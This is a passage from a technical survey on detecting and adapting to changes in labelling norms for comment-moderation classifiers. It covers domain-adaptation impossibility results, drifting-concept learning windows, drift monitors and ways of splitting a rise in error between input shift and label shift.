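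Now suppose the network learns to add 1 to every source number and subtract 1 from every target number. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can tell them apart. But the correct label for a source input is now 1 if the new number is above ½, while for a target input it is 1 if the new number is below ½. Any classifier that uses only the new numbers is right about each of them in one set and wrong in the other, so

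error_S + error_T = 1

and λ* has risen from 0 to 1. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the source is wrong about every target input. The original labelling rule never changed. The network discarded the information about which side of zero a number came from, and without it the rule appears to have reversed.

They also proved a more general limit on methods of this kind. If the features have the same distribution in source and target, the two errors must add up to at least half the squared Jensen–Shannon distance between the label frequencies. This distance is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for frequencies with no overlap. If 10% of source comments and 40% of target comments are unacceptable, the errors add up to at least 4.6%. The bound is weak. In the example with the shifted numbers, half the inputs in each set have the label 1, so the bound is 0, although the errors add up to 1.

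Their experiments give some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. They trained networks with aligned features to recognise digits in one collection of images (the source) and tested them on another (the target). The three collections they used differed in how often each digit appeared. Accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. Digits have fixed meanings, so the experiments show that alignment can do harm even without a new norm. If the norm does change while the comments stay the same, there is nothing to align, and the method leaves the old labels in place.

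### Two opposite norms and the same data

A better learning method might seem able to work out the new norm from unlabelled comments. To see why none can do so without further assumptions, suppose the newspaper has adopted a new rule about mocking politicians and nobody has labelled any comments under it. In a strict world, the rule bans all such mockery. In a lenient world, it expressly allows it. The argument then runs as follows:

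1. The learner receives labelled source comments and unlabelled target comments, and nothing else that depends on the new rule.
2. In both worlds, the source labels follow the old norm.
3. In both worlds, the unlabelled target comments come from the same distribution.
4. So any data that the learner might receive are equally likely in both worlds.
5. A learner is a procedure that turns data into a classifier, possibly with some random choices. It therefore produces the same classifiers with the same probabilities in both worlds.
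6. Any label that a classifier gives to a type B comment is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its mistakes on type B in the two worlds therefore add up to 30% of target comments.
7. So in at least one of the worlds, the learner's average error is 15% or more from type B alone.

The argument doesn't depend on the amount of data or the type of learner, so it also applies to a language model that has read most of the internet, unless something it read reveals the newspaper's new rule. A learner can limit its error from type B to 15% in both worlds by labelling type B at random, but it can't do better than that in both.

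The argument applies to measuring error as well as to learning. The existing classifier has a target error of 43% in the strict world and 19% in the lenient one. The newspaper's data are the same in both worlds, so any estimate calculated from them will be wrong by at least 12 percentage points in one of the two. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined only if the source data, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave exactly one possible P_T(Y | X). No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift.

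Researchers have reached the same conclusion in several settings. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves it for a stream of images whose labels change while the images don't. A sample of unlabelled images has the same likelihood under both labellings, so no statistical test on those images can show which labelling is in force. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which adding labelled source data still doesn't determine how the target is labelled. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) finds the same obstacle when a network replaces the raw inputs with learned features. If the probability of a label given those features changes and there are no target labels, the data no longer determine the joint distribution of features and labels in the target. In the extreme case in *Environment and Distribution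 Shift*, the photographs stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog" and the reverse, so a classifier that was always right becomes always wrong.

Weighting can even turn a good classifier into a useless one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) place inputs on a line from 0 to 1 and consider only classifiers with a single cut-off, labelling inputs 1 below it and 0 above it. In one version of their example, source inputs are spread evenly over the line, and their correct label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9.

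Without weights, the best cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies about 10% of the source. With weights, only the source inputs above 0.9 count, and the best cut-off is 1. If the labelling rule is fixed, every target label is 1, so the weighted classifier is always right on the target and the unweighted one is always wrong. If the rule has reversed for inputs above 0.9, these results are swapped. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from the data whether to use the weights.

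The joint error λ* doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It is 0.2 under the fixed rule and 0.1 after the reversal, because a single cut-off fits the reversed labels better. So λ* can be small even when the norm has changed, if the classifiers in H were too simple to follow the old norm.

### Signs of the new norm in the comments

One could object that premise 3 is unrealistic. If a newspaper bans mockery of politicians, some readers will complain, others will reply to a mocking comment that mockery is no longer allowed, and more people may report comments that break the rule. None of this would happen in the lenient world. If the input includes replies and reports, P_T(X) differs between the two worlds, so unlabelled data can favour one over the other.

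The objection is correct about many real changes of norm. But to get from the signs to the labels, the newspaper has to assume something about how they are related. Suppose readers have always reported 2% of acceptable comments and 30% of unacceptable ones. If a share q of type B comments is now unacceptable, the expected report rate for type B is

0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q

Under the old norm, q was 0 and readers reported 2% of type B comments. If they now report 30%, the formula gives q = 1, and the newspaper can infer that all mockery of politicians has become unacceptable.

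This inference assumes that the chance of a report, given the correct label, has stayed the same. If supporters have organised a campaign to report every joke about the politicians, the report rate for type B might also rise to 30% under a norm that still allows the jokes. The 30% figure for violations is also uncertain, because the archive contains no unacceptable type B comments. The newspaper has to take the figure from other types and assume that readers report banned mockery equally often. It could check these assumptions by having someone judge a sample of the reported comments under the current norm, but that would mean collecting new labels.

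The strength of reports as evidence also depends on what the norm is. If the newspaper wants to reject whatever its readers find unacceptable, a rise in reports is fairly direct evidence of a new norm. If the norm is a rule that the editor wrote, a rise in reports is evidence only of what readers think, or what they think the rule is. If the editor changes the rule without telling readers, there may be no sign of the change until the moderators start to apply the new rule.

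The correction for label shift in *Environment and Distribution Shift* follows the same reasoning as the calculation with reports, and assumes that P(X | Y) is fixed. The engineer measures how often the classifier confuses the classes on source data, counts how often it predicts each class on the target, and solves linear equations for the new class frequencies. This requires no target labels because the assumption supplies the connection between inputs and labels.

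The assumption fails if the newspaper bans mockery of politicians, because type B moves from one class to the other. If only the norm changes, the classifier flags exactly as many comments as before. Because the method relies on the assumption to recover the labels, it then produces a confident but wrong estimate that the share of unacceptable comments hasn't changed.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods are consistent with the impossibility results because assumptions that connect source and target exclude some of the possible target distributions before anyone collects a target label. For example, *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that unlabelled target data are sufficient under its model of the shift and some further conditions.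 These include that every class still occurs in the target and that the input distributions of the different classes are linearly independent, so that no class looks like a mixture of the others. But the unlabelled data aren't always enough to tell whether the model describes a particular change of norm.

Importance weighting does not use such signs even when they are present. If readers start complaining about the moderators, the discriminator will detect the change, and old comments that contain similar complaints will get larger weights. But those comments will keep their old labels, and so will every comment that mocks a politician.

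### Why a fixed norm is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* shows that a learner without target labels can fail just as badly under a fixed norm as under a changing one. It proves that assuming the same labelling rule in source and target, plus either a small divergence or a small λ* but not both, does not guarantee success.

The proof for a fixed rule and a small divergence uses two sets of comments. The archived comments are all acceptable, and each has an odd number of characters. Each new comment has an even number, but lengths are otherwise distributed in almost the same way. The engineers consider only classifiers that apply a cut-off to comment length. These can hardly distinguish the two periods, so the divergence is small.

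One possible norm accepts every comment, and another accepts only comments of odd length. Both agree with every label in the archive, and either could have been in force all along, so the labelling rule is fixed in both cases. The two-worlds argument now applies to these two fixed norms instead of two new ones. A classifier's target errors under the two norms add up to 1, so under at least one of them the learner has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time.

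To cover the case of a fixed rule and a small λ*, the proof changes the example with inputs on a line. Above 0.9, the source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 1, and the target contains only the even-numbered points between them. One rule labels the even-numbered points 1 and another labels them 0. Under either rule, some cut-off fits both source and target fairly well, so λ* is small, and narrowing the region above 0.9 can make it arbitrarily small. But the learner doesn't know which cut-off that is. The divergence is large because all the target inputs lie in a region that contains only a tenth of the source.

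Both constructions depend on target inputs that never occur in the source, so the source data don't determine their labels. According to the paper, requiring that every target input can occur in the source would change little, because the missing inputs can be given a tiny probability. If one archived comment in a million has an even length, an archive of 1,000 comments has a 99.9% chance of containing none. The weights for comments of even length would be around a million, and the weighted estimate would be correct on average over many hypothetical archives but useless for the newspaper's actual archive.

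The bound guarantees success when the divergence and λ* are both small, without assuming that the labelling rule is fixed, which is why the paper calls covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant" in its setting. But if the new norm reverses the labels on comments that are common in both periods, λ* can't be small for any set of classifiers. The bound therefore guarantees success under a changed norm only where the change affects few of the comments that source and target share.

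The theorems concern the worst case, and no sensible newspaper would judge comments by whether their length is odd or even. In practice, engineers also assume that similar comments usually deserve the same label. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* acknowledges that adaptation often works, and asks for assumptions that an expert in the subject could judge and that would also support a proof. A moderator can say with confidence that the number of characters is irrelevant, but she would find it harder to tell whether a new slang word is a harmless nickname or an insult if she knew only that it appears in the same kinds of sentence as an older word.

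Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect, and the learner needs no more labelled source examples than in ordinary learning. Redko and colleagues list covariate shift among the assumptions behind this work, so a newspaper could replace labelled comments with unlabelled ones in this way only if it already knew that its norm had not changed.

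## What can be guaranteed with fresh labels

The two-worlds argument no longer applies once moderators judge comments under the new rule, because their verdicts differ between the strict world and the lenient one. But fresh verdicts accumulate slowly, and if the norm keeps changing, the oldest go out of date while the newspaper is still collecting the rest. The newspaper therefore has to decide how old a verdict can be and still be used to retrain the classifier.

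### A rule that moves a little at a time

*Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies a learner that receives a random input, predicts its label and then sees the correct one. An adversary picks the whole sequence of labelling rules in advance, but the rules for consecutive examples may disagree on at most a fraction Δ of inputs. This limit excludes rules that switch at random, which no learner can follow, as Widmer and Kubat's extreme example showed.

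Their learner uses only the latest n examples and picks the classifier in H that makes the fewest mistakes on them. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) also considers drift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which allows for labellers who sometimes disagree. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) gives a short derivation of how large n should be in that case. The *excess error* is how much more often the trained classifier is wrong on the next comment than the best classifier in H, and d is again the VC dimension of H.

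1. If the rule never moved, n labelled comments would give an excess error of order √(d/n). This is the sampling error.
2. A label that is k examples old follows a rule that differs from the current one on at most a share kΔ of comments. Over the whole window, the average is about nΔ/2.
3. Stale labels can make the chosen classifier look better than it is and the best classifier look worse, so this average counts twice. The staleness is therefore about nΔ.
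4. Leaving out constants, the excess error is at most √(d/n) + nΔ.
5. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n = (d/4Δ²)^(1/3), and the error at that point is about 1.9 · (dΔ)^(1/3).

With d = 100 and Δ equal to one in a million, the best window is about 29,000 labels.

| Labels in the window | Sampling error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,924 | 0.185 | 0.003 | 0.188 |
| 29,240 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
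| 292,400 | 0.018 | 0.292 | 0.311 |

The German newspaper in Justen and colleagues' paper labelled about 12,800 comments a month, so 29,240 labels would take it a little over two months. At that volume, with a Δ of one in a million, changes in the norm could alter the labels on up to 1.3% of comments a month, or about 15% a year.

Δ is a rate per labelled example, so a newspaper can lower it by labelling more comments. If the newspaper here labelled a tenth of its comments while its norm moved at the same speed, Δ would be ten times larger. The best window would shrink to about 6,300 labels, which would take five months to collect, and the sum would rise to 0.19. Halving the error would take eight times as many labels per month.

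### Whether a better method exists

*On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proves that no method can, in general, achieve an excess error of lower order than (dΔ)^(1/3). A learner can therefore guarantee an excess error of ε only if Δ is at most of order ε³/d, and it can reach this limit up to a logarithmic factor.

If every label exactly follows some rule in H, the sampling error falls to about d/n and the best achievable error is of order √(dΔ). In the numerical example, the best window is then about 10,000 labels and the sum is 0.02, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Labels on acceptable conduct are unlikely to be that clean, because participants in Keswani and colleagues' experiment departed from their own usual answers 6% to 20% of the time.

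Helmbold and Long also show that some error is unavoidable even with perfect labels. They imagine a truck rolling slowly along a dusty road, either spraying water or empty. Every minute, a learner predicts whether a random point on the road is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry in both cases, so their labels don't help the learner tell whether the truck is spraying, and it has to guess the first time it gets a point behind the truck. With many trucks on many roads, it has to make many such guesses. Each road could stand for a kind of comment that a newspaper's moderators may or may not have started to reject.

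All these window sizes depend on Δ, which a newspaper doesn't know. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) solves this problem by comparing the latest r labelled comments with the latest 2r. The method doubles r as long as no classifier in H has a noticeably different error rate on the two sets. When one does, the method stops and trains on the latest r. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the result is as good, up to a constant factor, as if the learner had known the drift in advance.

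To look for such a classifier, one flips the labels on only the newer half of the 2r comments and trains on both halves. If nothing has changed, the two halves now have opposite labels for the same kinds of comments, and no classifier can match much more than half of the labels. If the ban on mocking politicians took effect exactly between the halves, a classifier that follows the old norm matches the labels on the whole older half and on the type B comments in the newer half, or 65% of the total.

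However, the guarantee makes the method slow to react. The method stops only when the difference between the latest r and the latest 2r exceeds four times the sampling error. In this example the difference is 0.15, so with d = 100 and a sampling error of √(d/r), stopping takes more than 71,000 labels from after the ban, or five and a half months of comments. With a lower threshold the method would react sooner, but the proof would no longer hold. Mazzetto and Upfal acknowledge that finding the best classifier exactly is computationally infeasible for many sets H. More recent work deals with computation in special cases. For example, *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gives an efficient method for linear classifiers and noisy labels, with an error term that again grows as Δ^(1/3).

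### A rule revised on a set date

The ban changes the labels on 30% of comments between one example and the next, so Δ is 0.3. With d = 100, the cube root of dΔ is about 3.1, which gives a bound of 310% on the excess error. This bound is useless because excess error can't exceed 100%.

The fixed window does badly here too. If the newspaper retrains every night on its latest 29,240 labels, most of the labels on type B will follow the old norm until 14,620 new labels have arrived. A classifier that minimises mistakes will therefore keep accepting mockery of politicians for about five weeks after the ban.

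Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, allow Δ to vary, with occasional large jumps. For labels without noise, their method sets its own window, and its error recovers after a jump as new examples replace old ones. The share of wrong predictions tends to zero if the total change grows more slowly than the number of examples. For one simple class of linear rules, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this without that condition. An editor who revises a rule five times and then leaves it alone meets the condition. If the editor instead makes an equally large revision every year, the condition fails, and the newspaper will continue to see a period of mistakes after each revision.

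If the date of the revision is known, the newspaper can restart by discarding every label from before it. The remaining labels all follow the new norm, but there are few of them. With d = 100, the sampling error is about 0.32 after 1,000 new labels and 0.10 after 10,000. A classifier that followed the old norm perfectly would be wrong on 30% of comments under the new one, so in the first few days a restart offers no better guarantee than doing nothing.

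If nobody announced the date of the change, a change-point method has to estimate it from the labels, as comparing r with 2r effectively does. A cruder option is to restart on a schedule. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests this on intervals that estimate how an updated model performs against the previous version and should miss the true value at most 5% of the time. When the data changed in sudden bursts, a running estimate missed 15.6% of the time, while one restarted every 2,000 examples missed 6.5%. The remaining excess over 5% came from bursts shorter than the 2,000-example window. Shorter windows would catch more of these bursts but use labels less efficiently.

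### When old labels still help

A full restart discards the labels on types A and C, which the ban didn't affect. If the newspaper knows that the norm changed only for type B, it can keep those labels, relabel type B and train on everything. If the ban covers every comment of type B, the newspaper can relabel them by reversing the stored labels. If it covers only some, such as mockery of a politician's appearance, moderators have to judge a sample of type B comments again.

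That sample can be small. Suppose a simple set of classifiers, with d = 10, can separate banned from permitted mockery. A thousand fresh labels on type B then give a sampling error of about 0.10 within type B, which adds only 0.03 to the error over all comments. A full restart with the same number of labels gave a sampling error of 0.32.

Measuring the classifier's error also takes fewer fresh labels. Under the full ban, the existing classifier is wrong on 90% of type B. With 100 fresh labels on type B, the newspaper can estimate this figure with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the archive is large enough to determine the error on types A and C, this gives a standard error of 0.9 points for the total error. Estimating the total as precisely from randomly chosen comments would take about 2,700 fresh labels.

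Both savings depend on knowing where the norm moved. Suppose the editor's new rule also covers a fifth of type A, and nobody notices. The old labels on those comments, which make up 12% of the source, stay in the training data, so the classifier keeps accepting comments it should reject. The fresh labels won't reveal the problem because they are all on type B. Unless an announcement identifies the region, the newspaper has to find it by testing.

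Old labels can also help when the rule has changed everywhere, if the new rule has a known relation to the old one. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study *posterior drift*, which is concept shift with P(X) fixed. That definition alone would allow every label to be reversed, so their theory also requires each input's more likely label to be the same under the old and new rules.

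Suppose 80% of readers used to find a certain joke unacceptable, 60% do now, and the newspaper wants to follow the current majority. The majority of seven old labels, each the verdict of a randomly chosen reader, matches the current majority 97% of the time. Matching that reliability takes about 81 new labels because opinion is now more evenly divided, so each old label is more informative than a new one. If the share had fallen to 40% instead, the seven old labels would give the wrong answer 97% of the time.

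Cai and Wei's classifier decides each case by a weighted vote among the most similar examples, with separate weights for old and new data. A version that tunes its settings to the data comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) extends the theory to cases where the label probabilities vary smoothly with the input under both the old and new rules.

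The value of a fresh label thus depends on how the two rules are related, which Hanneke and Kpotufe study in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020). Old data can make a classifier worse than it would be without them, a problem called *negative transfer*. According to *Help Me Help You* (2024), a method that adapts to how useful the source is avoids this automatically. The paper contrasts such methods with tests that decide whether to reject the source from unlabelled target data alone. Those data can't reveal a new norm if the comments stay the same.

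Labels can become less reliable even when the norm has not changed. If labellers make random mistakes on a share η of comments, a classifier with true error e appears to have an error of η + (1 − 2η)e. When η rises from 5% to 15%, a perfect classifier's apparent error rises by 10 percentage points, but it is still the best classifier, so the old labels remain just as useful. The comparison of r with 2r would still count this as a change and might shorten the window. *Beyond Discrepancy* proves a similar result for linear regression: if only the noise varies, the learner should use the whole history, although the usual measures of drift suggest discarding old data. This holds only if the mistakes are random. If tired moderators miss sarcasm in particular, their mistakes would change which classifier fits the labels best.

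### Whether norms drift slowly

A limit on Δ is plausible for a standard that follows the opinions of many people. In the example of jokes about religion, 20% of readers found them unacceptable at first and 60% did two years later. If such jokes make up 2% of comments and the newspaper labels 12,800 comments a month, Δ is about 2.6 in a hundred million.

The formula then gives a window of about 333,000 labels, or 26 months. This is longer than the two-year period, so the classifier is trained on all the data and will accept the jokes, although most readers now object. The guarantee still holds, because accepting the jokes adds only 0.4 percentage points to the total excess error, but the classifier misjudges every joke of this kind. A newspaper that cares about such a category should choose a separate window for it.

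The pattern of change matters as well as its speed. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) analyses a model that learns from a window of recent tasks. If the tasks vary around a fixed centre, a longer window is always better. If they move steadily in one direction, a longer window is always worse. If they wander at random, an intermediate length is best. Opinion about a joke could follow any of these patterns, and a few months of labels may not show which.

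Written rules usually stay fixed for a while and then change abruptly. Mohri and Muñoz Medina similarly suggest that political sentiment stays stable until a major event such as a debate or a speech. When change follows this pattern, a learner can compare whole periods instead of single examples. But they note that their measure of the difference between periods requires labels from both. The substitute they propose uses only unlabelled data, so it would miss a change of norm.

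### Who supplies the labels

In Helmbold and Long's model, the learner receives the correct label after every prediction, but a newspaper has to pay moderators for labels. Hanneke and colleagues describe a method that requests labels only near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, assuming linear rules, noiseless labels and evenly spread inputs. The share of inputs that need labels is of order √(dΔ). This is 1% in the numerical example, but the logarithmic factor in the theorem multiplies it by about 28. The saving relies on slow drift, because a linear rule that moves slightly changes labels only near its boundary. A ban can reverse labels far from the boundary, on comments that the classifier confidently accepts and would never send to a moderator.

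Labelers must also apply the current norm. Moderators may learn what a revision means only days after its announcement, as Meta's did in January 2025, so it is safer to restart on the date they begin using the new guidance.

Having moderators check only the comments that the classifier flags, as many newspapers naturally would, would hide the effect of the ban in the running example. The ban turns the flags on type B from mistakes into correct decisions, so the moderators would find fewer mistakes than before, even though the classifier's true error rose from 9% to 33%.

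*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives an upper limit on a classifier's current error that holds at all times simultaneously, even if labels arrive late and their number varies between periods. The limit requires the labelled cases to be a uniformly random sample of the current period's cases. A newspaper would therefore need to have moderators judge some comments that the classifier accepted and no reader reported.

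## How practitioners find out which shift they face

The newspaper needs to know which shift has made the classifier worse to decide what to do with its archive. It can run some checks with only the comments, but others require new verdicts, or a second verdict on a comment that somebody has already judged.

### Comparing the comments

The newspaper can compare the comments from two periods without labelling any. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *NICO++*, give a measure for this, which they developed to compare sets of photographs, such as dogs on grass and dogs in water. With no restriction on the classifiers, it is half the total difference in frequencies:

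½ · Σ |p_T(x) − p_S(x)|, summed over all inputs x

In the running example, this equals half the divergence, so it is 0.4 when the new controversy grows and 0 when the newspaper only bans mockery of politicians. The formula does not use labels, so a larger sample of comments would not help detect the ban.

Zhao and colleagues measure concept shift by how often the old and new rules disagree. They calculate this rate on the source and target data and keep the smaller figure. Zhang and colleagues use much the same measure but keep the larger figure too. The calculation requires both rules, so unlabelled comments alone are not enough.

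For real comments, the newspaper can train a discriminator, as it did to estimate the weights, and count how often it correctly labels unseen comments as old or new. If the comments haven't changed, it will be right about 50 times in 100, with a standard error of 5. In the example with the new controversy, the best discriminator is right 70 times in 100, which is four standard errors above chance. So a small sample is enough to detect a large change in the mix.

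With a large sample, the test can detect changes that don't matter. On 100,000 comments, a discriminator that is right 50.5% of the time is three standard errors above chance, but the difference it detects may not affect the classifier's error rate.

### DriftGuard

Engineers often monitor the classifier's outputs as well as its inputs. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system that monitors both. It compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch and starts retraining if any monitor passes a threshold. They tested it on Civil Comments, a public dataset of comments on online articles, using a target batch from 2017 and a classifier trained on earlier comments.

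| Monitor | What it measures | Change on Civil Comments | Alarm | Can it respond if only the norm changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Distance between the frequencies of short character sequences | 0.078 | No | No |
| Identity attacks | Share of comments that annotators rated as attacks on a group | +3.3 points | Yes | Only if the annotators' standard changes |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the classifier is, on average | +0.007 | No | No |
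| Predicted toxicity | Share of comments that the classifier flags | −0.1 points | No | No |
| Missed violations | Share of comments labelled toxic that the classifier accepts, out of all comments | +1.2 points | Yes | Yes, if the norm becomes stricter |

The text monitor's threshold was 0.30, so a system that relied on that monitor alone would have missed the increase in attacks on groups. This is good evidence for monitoring particular kinds of content separately when contexts change.

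However, most of these monitors would miss a new norm. If the comments stay the same and nobody retrains the classifier, it flags the same share of them with the same confidence. Only the monitor for missed violations compares the classifier's verdicts with toxicity labels. In the running example, the ban would raise that monitor's reading by 27 percentage points, because type B comments make up 30% of the total and the classifier accepts 90% of them. If the newspaper lifted a ban instead, comments that the classifier had wrongly accepted would become acceptable, so the reading would fall and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

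Even a stricter norm can be detected only if somebody supplies labels under it. Xin and colleagues had labels for all their test comments, but acknowledge that a live system may have to wait for labels. They suggest substitutes, including later reviews, disagreement between models and lists of high-risk words. Later reviews would reflect a new norm once the reviewers applied it. Disagreement between old models would not, and a word list would only after somebody updated it.

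Their other test shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of an alarm. They trained a classifier on toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset and applied it to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be difficult for classifiers. Missed violations rose by 13 points, and accuracy was only 56%. The comments in the two datasets were very different, but so was the standard for labeling them, since an insult that attacks no group can be toxic without being hate speech. Some of the mistakes may therefore be due to the different norm.

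Retraining on 800 selected comments from the new dataset raised the share of violations the classifier found from 71% to 85%, and its accuracy to 60%. The improvement doesn't show which kind of shift caused the errors, because fresh labels can help with both. Xin and colleagues say their offline experiments leave out some features of real moderation, including policy changes.

### Falling accuracy on new labels

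A newspaper whose moderators check every comment gets new labels every day, so it can track the classifier's error rate against their decisions. In the running example, the new controversy raises the error from 9% to 19%. A ban on 42% of type B comments, with no new controversy, would raise it by about the same amount, since 0.30 × 0.42 × 0.80 is about 0.10, so the newspaper can't tell the two cases apart from the total error alone.

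Justen and colleagues faced this ambiguity with their German newspaper comments. They trained two classifiers on equal numbers of comments, one using only comments from the year before the test period and the other using a random sample from the whole period, excluding the test comments. Researchers usually divide their data the second way. Both classifiers were tested on comments from November 2019 to June 2020 and compared by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of rejected comments that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1.

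The classifier trained on the random sample scored 0.632, and the one trained on earlier comments scored 0.590. Random sampling, the usual procedure, therefore makes a classifier look better than it will be in use, because the training data include comments from the test period. The difference was 0.04 in November 2019 and grew to 0.12 by March 2020.

A classifier trained on earlier comments scored 0.64 in January 2020, 0.53 in March and 0.47 in June. Justen and colleagues attribute the drop to new vocabulary from the COVID-19 pandemic and the abuse that came with it. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April, and new words for lockdowns and compulsory masks also appeared in the comments.

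New vocabulary is a plausible explanation, and the word counts show that P(X) changed. But the labels are the moderators' decisions, so they can't show that the moderators' standard stayed the same. If the newspaper had also begun to reject false medical claims that spring, accuracy would have fallen too. F1 also depends on how common rejected comments are in a given month, and the reported recall fell only from 0.66 in November to 0.61 in June, much less than F1 did. To separate these causes, someone would have had to judge some of the same comments in both periods.

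The other experiment by Justen and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They divided the data into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Classifiers scored up to 0.31 lower on later periods than on their own, but they did little or no worse on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that news coverage keeps returning to earlier topics, so later comments still contain most of the older vocabulary.

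A changed norm would probably have produced a different pattern. If the newspaper bans mockery of politicians and nothing else changes, a perfect classifier for either norm is wrong about 30% of the labels made under the other. The small losses on earlier periods are therefore evidence against a large reversal on comments that were common throughout. They provide little evidence about a new rule for pandemic comments, because the earlier periods contained hardly any.

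### Splitting a rise in error

If the newspaper has labelled comments from both periods, it can estimate how much of a rise in error comes from each kind of shift. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, describe the standard way to do this, which changes the inputs first and the labels afterwards:

error_T − error_S = (weighted source error − error_S) + (error_T − weighted source error)

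The weighted source error is the error the classifier would have on the new mix of comments under the old norm. If the new controversy and the ban arrive together, the error rises by 34 points, from 9% to 43%. The weighted source error is 19%, so 10 points come from the inputs and 24 from the labels. The 24 points are the relabelling term, which the newspaper couldn't calculate when it had no labels under the new norm.

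With only three types of comment, the newspaper could also compare the error within each type, which only the ban changes.

Here the order of the changes doesn't affect the split, because type B is equally common in source and target. Suppose instead that the new norm reverses the labels on type C, raising the classifier's error on it from 30% to 70%, and that type C also grows from 10% to 50% of comments. Total error then rises from 9% to 39%.

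If the inputs change first, they account for 10 points and the labels for 20. If the labels change first, they account for only 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 points, because type C is still rare, and the inputs account for the remaining 26. The new norm does more damage once type C is common, so 16 of the 30 points depend on both changes together. Any report of such a split should therefore state which order it used.

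### Comments common to both periods

The split also requires comments that occur in both periods. If a kind of comment is missing from the source, as the chatbot comments of type D were, there is no old error to compare with the new one. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare the old and new labels on a *shared distribution*, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both source and target:

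s(x) is proportional to p_S(x) · p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x))

In the running example, the shared mix is 39% type A, 39% type B and 22% type C. The rise in error has three parts. The first comes from replacing the source mix with the shared mix under the old norm, the second from changing the norm on the shared mix, and the third from replacing the shared mix with the target mix under the new norm. Type D is absent from the shared mix, so its errors count towards the third part, as an effect of new inputs.

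| Mix on which the newspaper compares the norms | Inputs, under the old norm | Labels | Inputs, under the new norm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 24.0 | 10.0 | 34 |
| Target | 10.0 | 24.0 | 0 | 34 |
| Shared, by the formula above | 3.4 | 31.3 | −0.7 | 34 |
| Shared, with s(x) proportional to the smaller of p_S(x) and p_T(x) | 2.7 | 40.0 | −8.7 | 34 |

The labels correctly come out as the main cause in all four rows, but the amount attributed to them ranges from 24 to 40 points. The shared mixes contain more of type B than either period does, so the ban has a larger effect on them. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend much on which shared distribution they chose. They also describe the division between the two input terms as somewhat arbitrary. The result is a safer guide to choosing a remedy than to the size of the change.

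To estimate the parts, a practitioner trains a discriminator to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. Each labelled source comment is weighted by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each labelled target comment by its estimated probability of coming from the source. For type C, the weights are 5/6 for source comments and 1/6 for target comments. Before rescaling, no weight can exceed 1, so comments that are rare in the source cause less trouble than they do in importance weighting. The method is meant for cases with enough target labels to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one.

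Their experiments show why a large label term doesn't prove that a norm has changed. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs without using their education level. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X), although both states defined employment the same way. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which makes employment more likely, so education was a hidden context. After the researchers added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

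The researchers also tested cases where accuracy fell because the inputs had changed. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under had 66% accuracy on the general population, and the method attributed the loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Collecting data on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers had created these shifts themselves, so they could check that the method pointed to the right remedy.

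One test on satellite photographs compared ordinary training with training a network to learn features that look alike in source and target. The second method reduced the loss from changed features but increased the loss from changed labels given those features, and it did no better overall. Zhao and colleagues had already derived this risk of aligning features.

### Finding the affected comments

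Average error can hide a large change that affects only a few comments. If the newspaper bans only a fifth of type B, overall error rises by 4.8 points, but error on the banned comments rises by 80. To find such cases, Singh and colleagues test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen size. They test separately for losses caused by a change in the inputs and losses caused by a change in the labels. If they find such a loss, they test which variables could explain it.

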